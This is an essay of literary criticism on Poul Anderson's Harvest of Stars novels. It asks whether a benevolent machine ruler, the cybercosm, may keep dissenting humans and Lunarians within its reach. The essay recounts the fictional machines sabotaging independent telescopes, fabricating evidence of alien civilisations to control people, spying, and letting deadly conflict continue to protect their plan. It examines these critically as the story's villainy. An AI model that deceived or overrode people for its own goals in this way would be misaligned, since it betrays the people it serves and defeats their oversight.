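A natural objection to the first premise is that most people don't have such ends. Greg Costikyan, reviewing the first novel of the series in Reason's *Escape from Earth*, writes that Anderson thinks few people share his love of open skies and challenge. On this view, most people would be happy in a stable, controlled society where they didn't have to work. Anderson would probably have agreed. He told Poole and Scott that he wondered how many people would want complete individualism. He mentioned the Society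 for Creative Anachronism, whose members dress up and fight as medieval knights, as a sign that modern life had freed people from too many rituals and obligations.

But the premise doesn't depend on majority support. If ninety-nine people in a hundred are happy to stay, that is a reason to leave them in peace, but it doesn't affect what the ruler may do to the hundredth. The majority does have a fair complaint if it has to pay for others to leave. Costikyan points out that the emigrants in *Harvest of Stars* must persuade everyone else to spend resources on a voyage that can never benefit them. Anderson's right to leave doesn't oblige anyone to take the emigrant in, so presumably it doesn't oblige anyone to pay for the journey either. By that standard, Lirion has no right to the Federation's antimatter and can only demand that the machines not stand in his way.

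Paul Shackley, who writes the blog Poul Anderson Appreciation, raises another objection. Libertarians often treat public provision as a loss of freedom, and Guthrie's remark about Sweden assumes the same. Shackley asks whether he would be freer if he had to pay to borrow library books, or if he had received no benefit when he was unemployed. By the cage definition he is plainly right, since a free library lets a poor reader do more. Anderson would probably answer that somebody has to pay for the library. In 1978 he complained about taxes that buy hardly anything people couldn't better provide for themselves. That complaint is reasonable about an ordinary state, but much weaker where machines do most of the work.

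So the cybercosm's generosity is not a good reason to resist it. Shackley's politics show that the right to leave doesn't depend on Anderson's economics. He would abolish the freedom to employ people who must work to survive, a position few libertarians would accept. But he also thinks people should be able to travel, explore and live beyond Earth if the technology exists, even though not everyone will want to. Poul Anderson Appreciation gives this as one of the real reasons for dissatisfaction with the machines' utopia.

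The second premise is true of fewer people than the novel's mood suggests. The ruler could always have granted Aleka's wish, and in the end her people live on an island in the Pacific. Kenmuir wants to know a fact that the authorities could have published. Even Lilisaire's people could in principle have had Proserpina as a province of the Federation. Rinndalir is the clearest example of the premise, because he wants distance from any ruler, and a ruler cannot give him that without ceasing to rule him.

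A simulation of the experience Rinndalir wants would not satisfy his wish to escape the machines' rule. This future has quiviras, machines that produce a virtual reality. Nicol uses one to talk to a simulation of the writer Jorge Luis Borges, who signs a book for him. Poul Anderson Appreciation quotes the word "heartbreaking" for Nicol's reaction. Afterwards he glances down at his hand as if it still held the book. The Lunarian conspirators also immerse Nicol in a simulation of Proserpina to win him over, but that simulation advertises a real place.

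The second premise therefore holds, but only for a few people. That is enough for the argument, which requires only that the ruler cannot satisfy some people, but it does not show that everyone under the cybercosm is oppressed.

The hardest objection for Anderson to dismiss is that the Lunarians who leave will still live under autocrats, the Selenarchs, so it is unclear why anyone should help them exchange a kind ruler for a haughty one.

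In *Thoughts On the Awards*, a 1983 letter to the Libertarian Futurist Society's newsletter, Anderson said he was puzzled that readers so often called his story "No Truce with Kings" a libertarian tract. Its characters do speak against planned societies and in favour of organic ones, which grow without a plan. But their organic society is feudal, and the story suggests that civilised societies always revert to feudalism. Anderson insisted that he was a storyteller and not a preacher. He also mentioned that some libertarian readers had objected to a suggestion in his novel *The Winter of the World* that human beings may be "constitutionally incapable" of keeping free institutions for long. The Libertarian Futurist Society's *40th anniversary celebration* finds the same "melancholy pessimism about humanity's future" in *The Stars Are Also Fire*.

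Anderson told Poole and Scott that there was something to be said for an established aristocracy with high standards, and that it could work reasonably well for a few generations, but he would not advocate it because "where it will end is all too obvious". He would probably say, then, that the Lunarians are entitled to leave even if they later govern themselves badly. Norway's king could have correctly predicted the Icelanders' feuds, but that would not have justified holding them back.

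This is a good answer for the lords but a weaker one for their retainers. Many retainers are loyal, and they may prefer a Selenarch of their own kind to a machine that was never born. But if leaving is a basic human right, they also have the right to leave the Selenarchs, and on a remote planetoid beyond Neptune the lords could prevent that because they would presumably own the ships.

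## Must a benevolent ruler keep people within its reach?

The conflict in *The Stars Are Also Fire* depends on the third premise, that the cybercosm will not let dissenters go. If it gave them a ship and let them leave, it could still look after everyone else, and the dissenters would have little left to resist.

The premise is too strong if taken literally, because the cybercosm holds on to people only as far as it can without open force. Lunarians settle Proserpina after Kenmuir makes his choice, and in the later novels the cybercosm works against them with refusals, spying and lies rather than an invasion.

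### Protecting people and protecting a plan

A benevolent ruler might keep people within its reach because free ventures are dangerous to the people involved and to their neighbours. In a review of *The Fleet of Stars*, Hibbert (1998) reports the cybercosm's argument that its restrictions let very different communities live together in peace and keep them from outgrowing the available resources. The earlier story gives this some support. When nobody on the Moon could control the Lunarians, one of them murdered a governor and the Moon came close to civil war.

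The other possible reason is that the cybercosm's plan for mind to outlast the stars requires a humanity whose behaviour it can predict. This reason doesn't depend on whether anyone gets hurt.

Both reasons usually lead to the same policy, since peaceful people are also easier to predict. But if somebody wants to do something harmless but new, a ruler protecting a plan might seriously object, while one that only wanted to protect people would not.

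Benevolent rule has to aim at its subjects' good. A father who keeps his small son off a railway line is acting for the boy's sake. If he stops the same son from leaving home at thirty because the family business needs him, he may still feed him well and be fond of him, but he is keeping him for the business. The cybercosm has a larger purpose. It believes that the survival of all thought is at stake, and that might matter more than anything the Lunarians want. But it is still sacrificing some of its subjects to a cause they never chose, as rulers with a creed have long done, even if more gently.

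On his blog Poul Anderson Appreciation, Paul Shackley tests whether a ruler is benevolent by whether it finds out what malcontents want and helps them do it. This is a little too generous, because some malcontents want power over other people, but that objection doesn't apply to the Lunarians' request for fuel in *Harvest the Fire*.

### The antimatter in *Harvest the Fire*

By the time of *Harvest the Fire*, Venator is a download and part of the cybercosm, which reactivates him for a task and gives him a robot body. The central intelligence tells him, "Our great peace lies once more under threat." He then meets Lirion and refuses the colonists' request for antimatter.

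Venator could have refused on safety grounds. Antimatter and ordinary matter destroy each other on contact and release enormous energy, so a shipload of antimatter would be a terrible weapon as well as a fuel. In the conversation that Poul Anderson Appreciation discusses, he argues instead that the colonists have nothing to offer in return, and he asks sarcastically whether Lunarians have decided that altruism is a virtue after all. His private reason is fear of a strange new society. When Lirion remarks that the cybercosm has its own ends, "which are not remotely human", Venator thinks, "How could they be?"

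Venator is the machines' best advocate, so this admission counts for a lot. He may still care about peace, since the colony's example might encourage the Lunarians who stayed on the Moon to revolt, and a revolt would kill people. But the risk of revolt is a reason to treat those Lunarians better, and it hardly requires him to keep the colony short of energy.

The refusal also leads to a crime. Lirion is working with a secret Lunarian organisation, the Scaine Croi, which plans to hijack the antimatter and needs a pilot. Falaire, one of the conspirators, seduces Jesse Nicol, the frustrated poet, who flies spacecraft for a living. The conspirators might kill Nicol instead of paying him, but Falaire's affection for him gives him some hope of being paid.

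Venator, now a brain in a box inside a hidden cupboard, spies on their meeting, but Lirion captures him before he can report it. According to kirkwood40's *Derring-Do on the Moon and Beyond* (2017), Nicol discovers the captive during the flight and has to decide what to do. He joins the conspirators on his own terms. kirkwood40 liked the book but thought it too short to explore the implications of its themes. Surely one implication is that the machines could have prevented the theft by granting the request or by selling the colonists a smaller amount under supervision.

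### The secret in *The Fleet of Stars*

The plot of *The Fleet of Stars* depends on an astronomical instrument that uses the Sun's gravity as a lens. A ray of light that just grazes the Sun bends by about 1.75 seconds of arc, or 0.0000085 radians. Dividing the Sun's radius, 696,000 kilometres, by this angle gives the distance at which such rays begin to meet, about 82 billion kilometres, or some 550 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The novel places its observatories there, as Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Subtler Wars, Part II* (2018) explains. Each one observes what lies on the far side of the Sun, so an observatory in the direction of Elnath, a star in Taurus, faces the crowded centre of the galaxy.

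Fireball built the first of these observatories, which revealed many planets around other stars but very few with free oxygen. People lost interest, and the instruments decayed after the company ended. By then physics had a single equation that explained every law of nature, though only the Teramind fully understood most of its solutions. The cybercosm replaced the old observatories with forty new ones, each run by a conscious machine, and shared the results with human scientists until the data became unintelligible. It then said it could not understand the data either, and allowed only sophotects to see the reports.

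The colonists on Proserpina did not accept this. Poul Anderson Appreciation recounts that they used already published data to trace the anomalies to the Elnath observatory, and spent years building a lens of their own. A rock wrecked the ship carrying it, and the rock was moving so fast that it must have come from outside the Solar System. Decades later a second lens reached its orbit but failed because of a defect that inspectors should have caught before launch. The colonists suspected tiny robotic saboteurs.

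In Hibbert's account, the machines' official explanation is milder. They say they are not keeping the observations secret and only want to understand them first, so that they can present them calmly. A cautious government might well delay alarming news for this reason, but it would not need to wreck other people's telescopes.

News of the suppressed discovery reaches Amaterasu, a planet orbiting another star, where Guthrie lives again in an organic body. A download of him travels to the Solar System to investigate. Meanwhile Fenn, a young former policeman, raids the station on Mars that receives the data. As Kirkus Reviews (1997) summarises what follows, his haul seems to reveal ancient machine civilisations in distant space, and Chuan tells him the same story. Guthrie doesn't believe it and organises a raid on the lens's focus, where he obtains data showing that no such civilisations exist.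 The Teramind has invented them to control people.

So there was no discovery to suppress. The secrecy probably made the fraud more convincing, because people are more inclined to believe information they had to steal. The fraud also explains the sabotage, since an independent lens would have shown that nobody was there.

The cybercosm's willingness to let people fight over its secret is the strongest evidence that it is protecting its plan. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *The Fleet of Stars*, rumours of the secret set off nearly thirty years of increasingly violent fighting, which ends in the deaths of two of the book's most likable characters. Kinna, Fenn's fiancée, dies in a gunfight on Mars. If the machines had mainly wanted to protect people from disorder, they could have ended the rumours by publishing the data. They let the fighting continue because the truth would have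 left people free to explore.

Chuan at least seems to know the harm this does. Long before he tells Fenn the lie, Kinna asks him about sensitive matters, and he becomes so sad that she feels as if she had stabbed him.

The heroes then face a choice like Kenmuir's, but with less information. Hibbert writes that they must decide, before they have time to examine what they have found, whether to publish it. Their only argument for publishing is that the machines had no right to keep the truth from everyone else. They can't argue that it will do more good than harm, because they don't yet know what it is.

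### Shackley's objection

In a 2021 post on Poul Anderson Appreciation, Shackley suspects that Anderson has invented "a false conflict." He predicts that superhumanly intelligent machines, if they ever exist, and humanity will go their separate ways. He thinks Kenmuir asks a good question when he wonders why Earth should ever destroy Proserpina, and he asks what is left to fight about when there is vast wealth and unlimited space.

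Shackley returned to the subject in 2026 and wondered whether Anderson had created "an artificial conflict for the sake of the narrative". He suggested that another writer could show people and machines working together on a cosmic scale. He also rejected the choice between abstract thought and a life of action that Lirion and Venator argue over, because human beings already do pure mathematics in addition to everything else.

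Anderson's own series offers some evidence for this view, because even there free people can apparently share a planet with a far larger mind. The colonists on Amaterasu have developed what Kirkus Reviews describes as a planetary consciousness, or Life Mother. Life Mothers guide the ecology of whole planets and grow new bodies for downloads. Their work resembles the cybercosm's management of Earth, yet Guthrie, who went to the stars because he could not have the freedom he wanted on Earth, chooses to live under a Life Mother.

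The best reply the novels allow is that the machines think on a time scale long enough for space to run out. Suppose settlers start with one planetary system and double the number they occupy every ten thousand years. After 37 doublings, or 370,000 years, they would need more than a hundred billion systems, which is about the low estimate for the number of stars in our galaxy. Many stars will shine for billions of years after that. If living things mean to fill the universe and the machines have other plans for it, the two will eventually meet, even if they first go separate ways.

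Chaos theory strengthens the reply. If human affairs are chaotic, a single colony on a ball of iron could upset the machines' calculations as much as a mass migration. Letting people go could therefore be risky even if few want to leave, and Anderson thinks few people share his tastes, according to Reason's review of the first novel.

This makes the cybercosm's fear understandable, but it doesn't justify its actions. The colonies around other stars are already out of its control, so it can't make the universe predictable by keeping Earth, the Moon and Mars quiet. The collision it fears is hundreds of thousands of years away, which leaves plenty of time to talk. When the machines caught one of Lilisaire's agents, they tried to persuade him. They could have made the same case to everyone, but they deceived people instead. So Shackley is right that nobody needed to fight yet, though he is probably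 wrong that there is nothing to quarrel about.

### Asimov's Machines and *Genesis*

Isaac Asimov imagined a ruler that does give up control. At the end of *I, Robot*, giant artificial brains called the Machines run the world economy for humanity's good and outmanoeuvre any group that tries to sabotage them. In a sequel, according to Poul Anderson Appreciation, the Machines phased themselves out because they considered self-determination the greatest human good.

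They could do this because human beings had programmed them to serve humanity, whereas Anderson's sophotects choose their own goals. Anderson kept something like Asimov's safeguards for simpler machines. A robot in *The Fleet of Stars* will never obey an order that is reasonably likely to endanger others, and tampering with its software burns it out. The minds that rule the Solar System have no comparable restraint on their ambitions.

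Asimov's story shows that a ruler can be powerful and kind without holding on to its subjects. It is an imperfect model, because the Machines decided on their own to withdraw, and the people who depended on them had no more say in that than in being ruled. A complete withdrawal by the cybercosm could also bring back some of the evils on Venator's list. The Lunarians on Proserpina ask for much less than that. The cybercosm could let them have their fuel and their telescope and still feed and heal everyone on Earth.

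Anderson returned to machine rule in *Genesis*, in which humans cannot travel between the stars and die out on Earth. Machine minds called nodes spread through the galaxy, and the node on Earth re-creates humanity. Poul Anderson Appreciation (2017) contrasts the nodes with the machines of the *Harvest of Stars* books, which lose interest in the outside world and turn inward after finding that everything new fits their theory. The nodes also enjoy their abstract creations, but they contemplate "a cosmos of realities" as well.

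The nodes in *Genesis* share the cybercosm's ultimate ambition. One speaker believes that if awareness is to survive the death of the stars, "it must make the universe over". But the nodes do not need everything around them to be predictable. Chaos, which Venator's job was to hold back, combines with quantum fluctuations to ensure that no node exactly resembles another, and any node can divide into several minds. A ruler that is curious about the universe also has a reason to welcome a strange new society, which the cybercosm sees only as a source of error.

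*Genesis* also casts doubt on the cybercosm's hope of predicting people. Earth's node, Gaia, is an immensely powerful mind, but Poul Anderson Appreciation quotes a passage saying she lacks the data and capability to model even the whole Earth.

But the later novel doesn't show that people and superior machines can live side by side as equals. By the time Gaia re-creates humanity, there are no dissenters left to release. The new people owe their existence to her and would have no way to reach another star if they disliked her rule.

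### How fair reviewers thought the book was

Reviewers of *The Stars Are Also Fire* agreed that Anderson favoured the rebels but disagreed about how fairly he treated the other side. McGath thought Anderson treated it fairly, setting liberty "not against the worst that totalitarianism can be, but against its best", though this praise still classes the cybercosm as totalitarian. Publishers Weekly found that Anderson's politics still coloured the story, and that it left the reader wondering about the human need for adventure and danger, which is a more open question than whether machines should rule.

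Varga, writing for libertarian readers, saw less ambiguity. She described the alternative to human freedom as "soulless" perfection, which makes the choice easy. In their later essay, Grossberg and Varga repeat her phrase but also praise the doubts and humane intentions that Anderson gives characters on both sides. They ask whether benign machine rule is compatible with the human spirit or is only a "seductive tyranny".

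Kirkus Reviews was the least impressed in 1994 and described the cybercosm as "a sort of cosmic Big Brother" that likes the status quo. The comparison with George Orwell's dictator fits the listening virus in Kenmuir's drink, but it leaves out the freedom from want, sickness and toil. Three years later, the same magazine described the Solar System of *The Fleet of Stars* as "benevolently ruled", although the machines behave much worse in that book. Kirkus also disliked that novel, calling it "flabby and meandering" and the whole series very disappointing. Publishers Weekly was kinder and called the machines' rule a "benign despotism".

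Hibbert ranked *The Fleet of Stars* with Anderson's best work, though he thought it lacked the grandeur of the earlier books. He did not think Anderson set out to write an explicitly libertarian novel, and he noted that most of its characters seem satisfied with their static society. While rereading *Harvest the Fire*, Shackley decided that the cybercosm had plainly identified itself as the villain.

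McGath's verdict holds for the people in the 1994 novel. Venator has good arguments and believes them, and Kenmuir recognizes their strength. Anderson treats the machines more harshly. He gives them a goal that has little to do with human happiness and, in the sequels, has them sabotage and lie in pursuit of it.
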